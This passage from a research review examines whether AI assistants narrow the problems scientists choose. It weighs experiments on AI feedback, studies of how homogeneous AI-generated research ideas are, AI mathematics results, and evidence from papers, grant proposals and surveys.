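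That percentage is relative to how often authors revise anyway. If authors would revise 20 of every 100 papers without the feedback, they would revise about 22.5 with it, or one extra paper in every 40.

The experiment was large and randomised, so it is strong evidence that AI comments change what some researchers do. But the revision rate counts every change equally, whether an author adds a missing citation or decides that the paper has answered the wrong question. Most of the revisions were probably closer to adding a citation, since a paper's question is usually settled by the time it is public. Learning about framing would require comparing the questions in the old and new versions and checking whether revised papers had become more alike.

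The feedback may have had more influence on later work. Authors who received it used language models more in their future papers, and they may have turned to the AI before they had settled on a research question.

The effects were strongest for teams at earlier career stages and teams with lower h-indexes (a measure of how often other papers cite a researcher's work). They were also stronger for authors from regions where English is not the dominant language, and for papers with fewer connections to the existing literature. More established researchers may have responded less because they had fewer problems to fix, colleagues who had already pointed them out, or less time to revise, so the difference doesn't show that they are better at resisting influence.

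### When researchers rate the same idea twice

Researchers' judgements also change from month to month without any obvious cause, which makes the influence of AI harder to detect. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked researchers at Duke University to complete two surveys, typically a few weeks apart. Each survey presented six AI-generated ideas and one control idea from a published paper close to the participant's field, all in the same format and in random order. The control idea was the same in both surveys, but participants didn't know it would be repeated.

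After excluding three researchers whose answers were extremely inconsistent, the paper's first version analysed 7,182 ratings from 57 others. Their average rating of the control idea rose by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between the surveys (p = 0.005). In the revised version, which includes 63 researchers and excludes nobody, the rise is 0.44 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

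Zhang and colleagues also tried eight ways of handling unusual answers. The average rise in ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points, and p from 0.036 to 0.226. Ratings may well have drifted upwards, but chance remains a reasonable explanation.

The evidence is clearer that individual researchers were inconsistent. The first version estimated that one person's rating had to change by about 3.1 points before anyone could be confident it was more than noise. A researcher could therefore rate the same idea five in March and seven in April without having meaningfully changed their mind.

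If the upward drift is real, there are several possible causes:

- An abstract idea may seem better on a second reading because it is easier to follow.
- Participants may have read a paper or heard a talk in between that made the idea look more promising.
- They may have grown used to the survey and become more generous with their scores.
- The AI ideas around the control idea may have made it look good by comparison, since participants rated it much higher than them in both surveys.

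Only the last of these involves the AI ideas, but any set of weaker ideas might have had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the ideas, the time of day or the number of days between surveys explained the change.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a separate test in which 24 researchers below faculty level rated the same seven ideas in both surveys. Ratings rose by 0.13 points, which was not significant, and they take this as exploratory evidence that repeating the survey does not by itself raise scores. The evidence is weak because the plausible range for that rise, −0.24 to 0.51, includes the 0.44-point rise in the main study. This group also saw AI ideas, so separating the effect of AI would take a third group that rated only human ideas, twice.

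Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change between the surveys in how much weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities when they judged an idea overall. This counts slightly against the idea that AI exposure had changed the participants' values. But the survey supplied the list of qualities, so a researcher who had started to care about something else had nowhere to record it.

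The control idea did show how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to choose new AI ideas that participants should like more. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the control idea, which had not changed, gained 0.44, so the higher score alone doesn't show that the new ideas were better. A study that compared researchers' questions before and after a month with an AI assistant could likewise attribute to the assistant changes that would have happened anyway.

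### Rejecting every suggestion

Many researchers believe that checking an AI assistant's suggestions protects them from its influence. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She says she isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active" and she doesn't feel bound by the comments.

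Requarth accepts that an expert can probably tell when a suggestion is wrong, but argues that noticing a change in their own view of the problem is a different skill. If an assistant points out a weakness in a draft, the weakness becomes more prominent to the researcher whether or not they like the proposed fix. A scientist can therefore reject every suggestion and still end up asking different questions.

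Suppose a neuroscientist is planning a study of why people remember less after a bad night's sleep. An AI assistant comments that stress might be responsible and recommends measuring the hormone cortisol. She knows why cortisol would be a poor measure in her study, so she rejects the advice and spends the afternoon designing a better way to rule out stress. She never gets round to asking whether tired people forget what they learned or fail to take it in. Her expertise helped her reject the measure, but the assistant's comment still determined which problem she worked on.

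The afternoon might have been well spent, since a human reviewer who raised the same concern would have been doing a good job. Requarth's argument explains how a researcher's questions could change without their noticing, but the new questions can be better, and a new concern can add to the existing list. It is an argument about fixation only if the new concern displaces others that the researcher would otherwise have considered.

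Much of the evidence in the essay concerns judgements rather than questions. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the irrelevant number influenced their decisions. A manipulated asking price influenced estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely insisted they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood. These cases of anchoring are good reasons to distrust experts who say nothing influenced them, but they don't show experts considering fewer possibilities.

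Fifty professional mammogram readers examined cases with and without cancer-detection software. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at spotting the difficult cancers when they used the software. It affected what they overlooked, which resembles fixation more than a biased estimate does. However, six people is a small group, and mammogram readers know in advance what to look for.

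Knowing how AI works may not help much either. Requarth cites a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

The autocomplete experiments best support Requarth's central claim, because even people who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions. However, the participants were not experts writing about their own fields. Requarth concedes that science may attract or select people who are unusually resistant to influence, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to be an exception. That seems fair when a researcher's only evidence is feeling uninfluenced. It is less persuasive as an argument that AI suggestions narrow how researchers frame problems, because experiments have not yet established that effect even in non-experts.

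### How well experts filter

An obvious reply to Requarth is that researchers are trained to separate good ideas from bad ones, and there is some evidence that they can. In both of Zhang and colleagues' surveys, participants preferred the published idea to the AI ideas, although the format didn't reveal which idea was published. This was a fairly easy test, since the published idea came from a paper that other researchers had cited and built on.

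The organisers of a larger survey invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and 6,749 took part. Senior researchers were the most critical, and the organisers concluded that their scepticism was justified. This supports the view that experience helps, though harsh scores alone don't show skill, because a reviewer who scores everything low will reject good ideas as well as bad ones.

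The evidence is less reassuring on whether experts can judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two studies by Si and colleagues. In the first, more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing (how computers handle language) wrote research ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing which came from AI. On average, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

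In the second study, researchers carried out the ideas, and the scores changed:

| Change in average score after the project | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The people who carried out the projects changed only about three experimental details in each and kept the proposed algorithms, so the AI ideas' scores probably fell because of weaknesses in the ideas themselves. Expert reviewers had overrated the AI ideas much more than the human ones. This seriously limits how well researchers can filter AI suggestions, because they usually have to decide whether to pursue one when it is still a page of text. The size of the gap may be out of date, since the AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank its ideas, and newer models may propose ideas that work better when carried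 out.

Project failure also filters out weak suggestions. A researcher who pursues one will often discover the problem within weeks and can then return to another idea, if they had one. Lasting fixation on a bad idea is therefore less likely than short experiments might imply. Researchers are less likely to abandon a suggestion that works reasonably well, such as the chess players' slower win.

Even perfect filtering wouldn't answer Requarth's argument, because researchers can filter only the ideas they receive. Suppose the assistant gives the sleep researcher five suggestions, all about stress, and she correctly rejects four and keeps the best. She has still considered only one explanation. She has to think of others from her own knowledge, and the studies of filtering do not measure whether researchers do this.

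The larger survey also found that scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. These preferences could keep researchers from adopting an assistant's framing of a problem. They could equally lead researchers to accept only suggestions that fit their existing framing and reject unfamiliar ones that would have broadened their thinking.

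Requarth would most like to see a study that follows scientists as they use AI in their own fields and looks for shifts they haven't noticed, but wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet run one. The drifting ratings at Duke suggest that such a study would need a comparison group, since scientists' questions change over the months anyway. Researchers could generate suggestions for every participant but show them to only half. If the scientists who rejected a suggestion later moved towards its topic more often than those who never saw theirs, rejecting it had not been enough to prevent its influence. Counting the other questions each group went on to consider would show whether that influence had narrowed their work.

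## Analyses of the research ideas AI systems generate

How much researchers converge depends on what AI assistants propose as well as on how readily people accept it. Suppose 1,000 researchers each receive an idea from an assistant and 5% of them pursue it. This leads to 50 projects on 50 topics if the ideas all differ, but about five projects on each of ten topics if the assistants keep proposing the same ten ideas. The 50 researchers may all have had good reasons for accepting in either case. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews research on this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same model and so make the same decisions and mistakes.

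AI systems can repeat suggestions even when they are given information about each researcher. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, gave a language model the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and had it propose one research direction for each. Twenty researchers received distinct ideas, while the other four formed two pairs that received near-duplicate ideas about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis. If all four worked in medical AI, as the topic implies, they made up half of the eight medical AI researchers in the test.

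The average similarity across all pairs of suggestions can hide this kind of overlap. When Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 95 researchers, that average was 0.33, but the average similarity between a suggestion and its closest match was 0.70.

A single model also repeats ideas. Si and colleagues (2024), whose reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, had one model generate thousands of ideas, and most were near-duplicates. Reviewers who judge ideas one at a time can't notice this. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) call such repetition design fixation in the model itself. "Concentration" is a safer word, since fixation in people means overlooking alternatives without realising it.

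### Ideas from sets of five papers

Tang and Yang measured concentration on a much larger scale. The revised version of their paper covers 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to supply chains. They identified the areas by grouping papers that cite much of the same earlier work, then drew sets of five related papers from each area. They gave an AI system the five titles and abstracts and asked it to propose a new research idea.

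They tested five systems. The simplest prompted a language model once for an idea. AIScientist revised its idea over five rounds, and ResearchAgent developed a problem, a method and an experiment in turn. Agent Laboratory simulated a conversation between a postdoc and a PhD student, and Co-Scientist ranked hypotheses against each other. All except the simplest could search the literature, but the search excluded later papers, so no system could look up what researchers did next. All the prompts included a request for novelty. Agent Laboratory's, for example, specified an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

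Each system ran on four open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPT-5.4 was too expensive for the full study, so it ran only on a sample from 2022.

One set of five papers was about how AI models can detect links between distant points in a network. Given this set, the five systems, which all used the same model, proposed PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN. All five proposals kept the papers' question and offered a new combination of techniques, many of them from the papers.

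Tang and Yang compared the breadth of the AI ideas with that of human papers from the same areas. For the other measures, they used later human papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth within an area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most common keywords in the following year that also appeared in the ideas or papers | 28.5% | 36.5% |

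The AI ideas were about 8% less spread out than the human papers and about 20% closer to where they started. The 8% difference could understate the loss of distinct ideas, as the measure of breadth did in the hypothetical example of the four researchers.

Originality is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas missed the next year's keywords. A truly original idea might miss them too, but these ideas stayed close to the papers they started from.

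AI ideas had lower breadth in 11 of the 12 fields, with gaps from 0.023 in physics to 0.047 in engineering. In mathematics, their breadth was very slightly higher, by an amount that could be chance. Even there, they stayed closer to their starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

Only about one AI idea in ten contained a new research question, though these were more common in sociology and business. Tang and Yang suggest that new social and business developments keep raising new problems in those fields. They don't report a comparable figure for human papers, so it is hard to say how unusual one in ten is. Many human papers also apply a new method to an old question.

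They also estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar earlier papers, and report that AI ideas scored 21% lower than the human papers. The score is logarithmic, so the gap in actual citations is closer to 10%. The estimate is also a weak guide to impact, because its correlation with the citations human papers received was only 0.17.

### How fair the comparison is

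A paper can cite another without sharing its subject. A study of hospital waiting times that cited a statistics paper only for its method would count as human research that had moved far from its starting point. The first version of Tang and Yang's paper, which covered only AI and machine learning, partly addresses this problem because it counted only papers that cited at least two of the five starting papers. Those citing papers were still further from the starting papers than the AI ideas were. The breadth result doesn't have this problem, since it compares all ideas and papers within an area.

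Some of the ideas' closeness to the starting papers comes from the instructions. Under its prompt, ResearchAgent had to build on one of the five papers and keep it as "the focal point", and the simplest system had to ground its idea in the five abstracts. Human authors had presumably read far more than five abstracts and had up to a year longer to learn of new developments. Wider reading seems to reduce the closeness, because the one system that couldn't search the literature stayed closest to its starting papers. Still, researchers who paste a few abstracts into a chatbot are using AI in much the same way.

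The AI ideas also shared starting points, but this could explain only part of the 0.045 gap in breadth score. Each set of papers led to 20 ideas from the open-weight models, one for each combination of system and model, and these would naturally resemble one another. Each area had 20 sets in a year, or up to 400 ideas, so fewer than 5% of the possible pairs of ideas came from the same set. Even if the two ideas in each of those pairs had been identical, the breadth score would have fallen by less than 0.03.

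A more serious problem is that the AI ideas are first drafts, but they are compared with published papers, which have been filtered and revised. Researchers drop ideas that seem too close to existing work, reviewers reject others, and experiments change the question along the way. A fairer test would give researchers the same five abstracts, ask them for an idea on the spot and measure how much their answers vary. Those answers might cluster too, since people usually think of ordinary solutions first. The results are therefore good evidence that raw AI proposals are narrower than published science, but not that they are narrower than researchers' own first thoughts.

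Uniform AI prose could also make different ideas appear similar when compared with an embedding model. To reduce this risk, Tang and Yang had a language model restate the question and method of every AI idea and every human paper in the same format, and compared only the restatements. This should remove much of the difference in style, but they measured every distance with a single embedding model.

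Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* that a model can vary its wording enough to seem creative while repeating a few underlying ideas. They studied admissions essays, unusual uses for objects and solutions to a personal problem. Human answers that scored higher for creativity tended to lie further from the common clusters of ideas. Among AI answers, this link was weak, absent or reversed.

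### Whether stronger models help

Four models generated most of the ideas Tang and Yang analyzed, and much stronger models now exist. The results for GPT-5.4 give some indication of what greater capability changes. Its ideas resembled papers cited about as often as the human follow-on papers, so it had caught up with humans on that measure. But its ideas were also more tightly clustered than any other model's. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 worked on far fewer sets of papers, all from one year.

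Newer models may not solve the problem. Moon and colleagues cite work suggesting that recent models' answers are more alike than older models' answers were. In their own test, 66 models each listed ten uses for a brick, and their lists were much more concentrated than those of 66 people.

Moon and colleagues' results are some evidence that the concentration of models' ideas removes good ideas along with bad ones. When people and models listed unusual uses for a brick, the human lists least like the models' lists were rated slightly more original. In the other tasks, the human answers least like the models' answers did as well as or better than the rest. Unusual research ideas may be riskier than unusual uses for a brick, however, because a failed project can take years.

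### Hypotheses about scientists' own puzzles

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, report the large survey in which scientists judged AI ideas based on their own preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted some background from each preprint, along with the puzzle its authors set out to solve. The researchers discarded any extract that revealed the authors' hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the remaining extracts.

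Nineteen of these systems were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were research agents that could search the web. The chat models' hypotheses for the same preprint were more alike than those of any other group. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more from those of the chat models, from those of the human authors and from one another. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models covered a wider or narrower range than scientists did.

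Switching to another company's assistant may not help much. Bao and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. In the first version of Tang and Yang's paper, ideas from different models were nearly as similar as ideas from the same model. Switching to a reasoning model may help more. Many current assistants already reason before they answer, so the chat models' results probably overstate the problem today.

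Unlike the similarity scores, the scientists' ratings provide little evidence about convergence, because each scientist received the five hypotheses that differed most from one another, with at least two from ordinary chat models and at least two from the other models. A researcher who asked one chatbot for five hypotheses would probably see more repetition.

Social scientists rated the AI hypotheses as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in the other fields did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models reproduce consensus and have little to reproduce where experts disagree about basic interpretations. These lower ratings can be consistent with the higher share of new questions that Tang and Yang found in sociology and business, because a new question can still be a poor one. Medical scientists were the most willing to adopt AI ideas, so repeated suggestions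 could have a larger effect in medicine than in a field where scientists reject most of them.

### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is a claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Bao and colleagues give an example about small loans to groups of poor borrowers, in which every member is responsible if one fails to pay. The puzzle is why borrowers repay these loans more reliably than similar people repay individual loans. The human hypothesis is that members watch and pressure one another. A null hypothesis might be that shared responsibility makes no difference, and that more reliable people choose to join groups.

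This matters for problem formulation because a null hypothesis can lead people to question the puzzle itself. People won't ask whether shared responsibility works if they consider only how it works.

Bao and colleagues trained a classifier to find explicit null hypotheses. Human authors proposed few of them, and every model proposed even fewer, including the agents that could search the web. The abstract's claim that no model proposes them spontaneously is stronger than the paper's reported results. The researchers think the likely reason is that scientists seldom publish null results, so few appear in the models' training data.

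The gap could have other causes. A puzzle about why something happens already assumes that it does, which makes a model less likely to generate a hypothesis that it doesn't. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have phrased theirs after finding no effect. The classifier also depends heavily on phrases such as "no effect", so it could miss a claim that two treatments work equally well.

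The finding concerns what models generate without being asked for a null hypothesis. A model would probably supply one on request, but a researcher who has already accepted the puzzle as given may not think to ask.

### New proofs of old problems

The mathematics results of late 2026 are strong evidence that AI systems can do more than rearrange what they have read. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that when a problem requires satisfying many constraints at once, finding even a poor approximate answer can be extremely hard.

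*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy to test it for errors. Specialists already had the "long code" and the "short code", and the new one was neither. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using another known code, which she considered more natural.

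So the model found an approach far from those a leading specialist would have tried. Aaronson writes that the new method for multiplying matrices in the release also takes a completely different approach from earlier ones. The release also answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most specialists had expected. Suggestions like these could break fixation in people who have spent years on the same few approaches.

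However, people had already stated these problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the results into 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The model had great freedom in how it solved the problems but did not choose them. The same was true of the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), each of which concerned a long-standing open problem.

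The mathematics results are compatible with Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas often contain new methods and seldom new questions, because solving a stated problem in a new way is a different ability from proposing a new problem. But the results challenge the suggestion that those methods are mostly recombinations, at least for the strongest models. Models also have an unusual advantage in mathematics, because they can try a strange construction and check whether the proof works. The systems that Tang and Yang tested only wrote proposals, so they had no way to test a strange idea.

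Some mathematicians still consider the choice of problem a human strength. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, lists choosing a problem and making a decisive reformulation among the contributions that deserve human credit. In 北京日报's *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), the researcher Cai Yunfeng says that AI can try out conjectures but may not be able to judge which questions are worth studying. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and similar opinions about whether AI could prove famous conjectures have not held up well.

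In the same article, Zhu Bin, another researcher, notes that a computer can verify a proof even when the statement it proves differs from the problem the researcher meant to solve. Proof checking catches errors in the reasoning, but a person still has to notice that the formulation is wrong.

A new method can also create new problems to study. 北京日报 quotes the mathematician Xi Nanhua on the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Euclid proved this more than two thousand years ago, but Euler's later proof, which used infinite series, opened up analytic number theory. If the strange code in the Unique Games proof turns out to have other uses, mathematicians will ask questions about it that nobody could have asked before. Many of them might converge on it, with good reason.

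Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. It should therefore be feasible to test problem finding directly. Researchers could ask several models and a group of mathematicians to propose new problems, rather than give a model 4,000 existing ones. Specialists who did not know the source of each problem could then judge which were worth solving and count how many were really different.

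## Evidence from published papers, grant proposals and surveys

If AI assistants give many researchers similar ideas and enough researchers act on them, published science should become less varied. Papers and grant records cover far more scientists than any experiment could, and they show what people chose to work on. But nobody assigned these scientists to use AI or go without it, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused any difference between those who used it and those who didn't.

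*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

A language model called BERT, trained to recognise the titles and abstracts of papers from AI journals and conferences, flagged 310,957 papers (0.75% of the total) as using AI. Its labels mostly matched those of human experts on a sample of 1,320 papers.

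The preprint *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Much of this gap probably reflects which scientists take up AI. The preprint's notes compare scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar citation counts up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year, a much smaller difference than in the overall comparison.

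### A narrower set of papers

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues computed an embedding for each paper, then repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field. For each sample they calculated:

knowledge extent = distance from the sample's average position to the paper farthest from it

The median was 4.63% lower for AI papers, and it was lower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. This measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but AI papers were also less evenly spread across topics, so outliers alone don't explain the result.

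The comparison is somewhat unfair because the AI papers share a method, while the other papers use every other method in science. Papers that all relied on electron microscopes would probably cluster too, since their abstracts would share subjects and technical terms. Comparing AI papers with papers that use one other common method would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

The 4.63% figure is a difference between two sets of papers, not a decline in the range of topics across science as a whole. The AI set is less than 1% of the total. If AI papers only added to everything else scientists publish, the overall range of topics would stay about the same. It would narrow only if AI projects replaced more unusual ones, and this comparison can't show whether they did.

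Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier paper cite one another:

follow-on engagement = citations among the papers ÷ possible pairs of papers

Ten papers make 45 possible pairs, so four citations among them would give an engagement score of about 9%. Engagement was 22% lower for papers that cited AI work, which would reduce those four citations to about three. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where people may unknowingly duplicate one another's work.

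Another explanation is that researchers in unrelated areas cite an AI paper because they want to use its method. A cancer researcher and a geologist who both borrow an image classifier have little reason to read each other's papers. This would also explain why papers citing AI work covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than papers citing other work.

### Research tools that suggest nothing

Most of the AI in this sample could not have suggested a research question. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. A biologist who uses one of these methods to classify cells already has a question, and the software helps answer it.

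Such tools can still affect which questions people choose, because they work better on some than on others. Machine learning usually needs a lot of data, so a scientist who wants to use it has a reason to pick a topic with plentiful data. According to the preprint's notes, AI use was more common in topics whose papers often mentioned "data" or "dataset". The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. AI use was almost uncorrelated with how often people had cited a topic's earlier papers or how readily funders supported AI research on it.

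Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that the clearest AI breakthroughs have come in fields with strong data infrastructure, such as structural biology and materials science. Scientists also seem to choose tractable tasks when they use chatbots. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the analysis found that scientists used AI most where the model already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest.

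Abundant data may not explain all of the narrowing. When Hao and colleagues divided topics into ten groups by how often their papers mentioned data, AI papers still covered a smaller range within each group. But counting mentions of data is a crude way to measure how much data a field has, and the shared-method problem would affect every group.

Fixation is still possible with these tools. Someone who has used one method successfully for years may stop thinking of questions it can't answer, much as Luchins's volunteers kept using a familiar routine on the water-jar problems. A scientist who considered such a question and dropped it for lack of data isn't fixated, but would leave the same publication record.

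AI can also direct research towards neglected topics if it supplies the missing data. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicted the structures of many proteins that nobody had mapped experimentally. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They have not yet found a similar shift in early-stage drug development.

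Hao and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and got consistent results. This makes it less likely that AI papers looked narrower only because most of them are recent. But their method detects AI use only when the title or abstract mentions it. A chemist who asked a chatbot what to study and then ran an ordinary experiment would count as working without AI.

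### Grant proposals from the same scientist

Grant proposals are closer to problem formulation than papers are, because scientists write them before doing most of the research. Proposals are usually confidential unless they are funded. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University study, covers funded, rejected and pending proposals from two large US research universities. About 1,600 went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and about 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The study also covers about 131,000 public descriptions of projects that the two agencies funded.

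They estimated AI involvement from the wording of each abstract. First they took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and expand it again. The AI versions used words such as "crucial" and "pivotal" more often, while the originals used more plain words such as "work" and "help". They then found the mixture that best fitted each new abstract:

word pattern of the abstract = (1 − α) × human word pattern + α × AI word pattern

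For projects starting in 2023 or later, many abstracts had an estimated share of AI-modified sentences near zero, and a second cluster had a share of around 10% to 15%.

Next, they measured how far each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the abstracts by that distance. An abstract at the 60th percentile was more distinctive than 60% of the others that year. Finally, they compared each scientist's abstracts with one another, which rules out the explanation that conventional scientists use more AI.

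The same scientist's abstracts were less distinctive when α was higher. The table compares abstracts with a fairly high α (the 75th percentile) with those with a fairly low one (the 25th percentile):

| Difference when AI involvement was higher | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance that a proposal won funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
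| Papers from a funded project so far | About 5% more | No significant difference |

Most of the additional NIH papers were not highly cited, and the newest projects had been running for only a year or two. Qian and colleagues suggest that NIH may reward incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, but they call this speculative. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because the agencies also differed when the researchers looked only at biomedical and clinical projects.

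A shift of four or five percentile points is modest. It would move a typical proposal from the middle of the ranking to about the 45th percentile. Rankings also can't show whether the proposals as a whole became narrower over time, because the ranking would stay the same if every proposal moved closer to earlier work by the same amount.

The authors offer a rival explanation, which is that scientists may use AI for proposals that were already conventional. For example, a scientist may write an adventurous proposal unaided and let AI draft a routine renewal.

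### Whether the idea or the wording changed

An immunologist who studies a rare skin disease might use an AI assistant to present her work as a step towards understanding inflammation in general, which the agency has funded heavily. She might then plan the same experiments as before, or drop those that concern only the rare disease. Either way, her abstract would be more similar to work the agency has already funded, but her research would have changed only if she dropped those experiments.

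Qian and colleagues tested whether AI wording alone could produce their result. They compared the 2021 abstracts with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5 and found almost no difference in average distance from the projects funded in 2020. This is good evidence that polishing the language doesn't make an idea look more conventional, especially since GPT-3.5 rewrote the entire text, while most scientists seem to use AI for only part of it.

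The test leaves a gap because it used 2020 abstracts, which people had written without ChatGPT, whereas a proposal from 2025 is compared with projects funded in 2024, many of which also contain AI wording. Two AI-assisted texts could resemble each other because they share that wording, even if neither resembles human writing any more than before. The test also used faithful rewrites, but a real assistant might add a standard aim or a claim about public health, which changes the content a little without changing the main idea.

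The result also depends somewhat on how the researchers detected AI. Results were broadly similar whether the detector was based on rewrites by GPT-3.5, Claude or Llama, but with a detector based on Gemini, the link between AI involvement and distinctiveness was not significant. Qian and colleagues think this is because most scientists were using ChatGPT at the time, which is plausible.

A more basic limit for studying fixation is that α measures who worded the abstract, not who thought of the project. If a scientist takes an idea from a chatbot but writes it up alone, the abstract will have an α near zero. It may have a high α if the idea was the scientist's own and a chatbot helped with the English.

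Proposals with a higher α differed no more from the same scientist's proposals of the previous two years than proposals with a lower α did. When they used AI, scientists seem to have stayed in their usual areas while presenting, or choosing, projects closer to what the agency had recently funded.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Scientists report having more ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

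A growing backlog could simply mean that testing is slow:

change in backlog = hypotheses added − hypotheses tested or dropped

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. This doesn't necessarily mean they had more ideas than before, because a laboratory whose equipment broke down would also report a longer backlog.

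More hypotheses are also not necessarily more varied. Suppose a team has three hypotheses about why a battery loses capacity: the liquid inside is breaking down, an electrode is cracking or a seal is leaking. An AI assistant adds nine more, all about different ways the liquid might break down. The team now has four times as many hypotheses but still only three kinds of explanation. Normalised entropy, the measure of evenness that Chen and colleagues applied to research ideas, falls from 1 to 0.52.

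The longer list could even make the team less likely to find the answer. If the team can run only three tests, it could have tested all three original explanations, but picking three of the twelve hypotheses at random gives it a one in four chance of testing the seal. A sensible team would group similar hypotheses first, but it would have to notice that they are similar.

The survey also asked scientists about the direction of their work. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that most described broader research agendas and greater ambition, while about half said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. Both can be true, since a scientist may read more widely and still pick the project most likely to succeed. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the hypotheses. It also relied on scientists' own impressions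 of AI's influence, which people often misjudge.

Records of what scientists type into chatbots avoid that problem. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. When exploring possible directions, scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the question or idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

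So some scientists receive AI suggestions at the early stage, where theory predicts the most narrowing. The messages can't show what the scientists had already considered or which proposals they later pursued.

### Published science since ChatGPT

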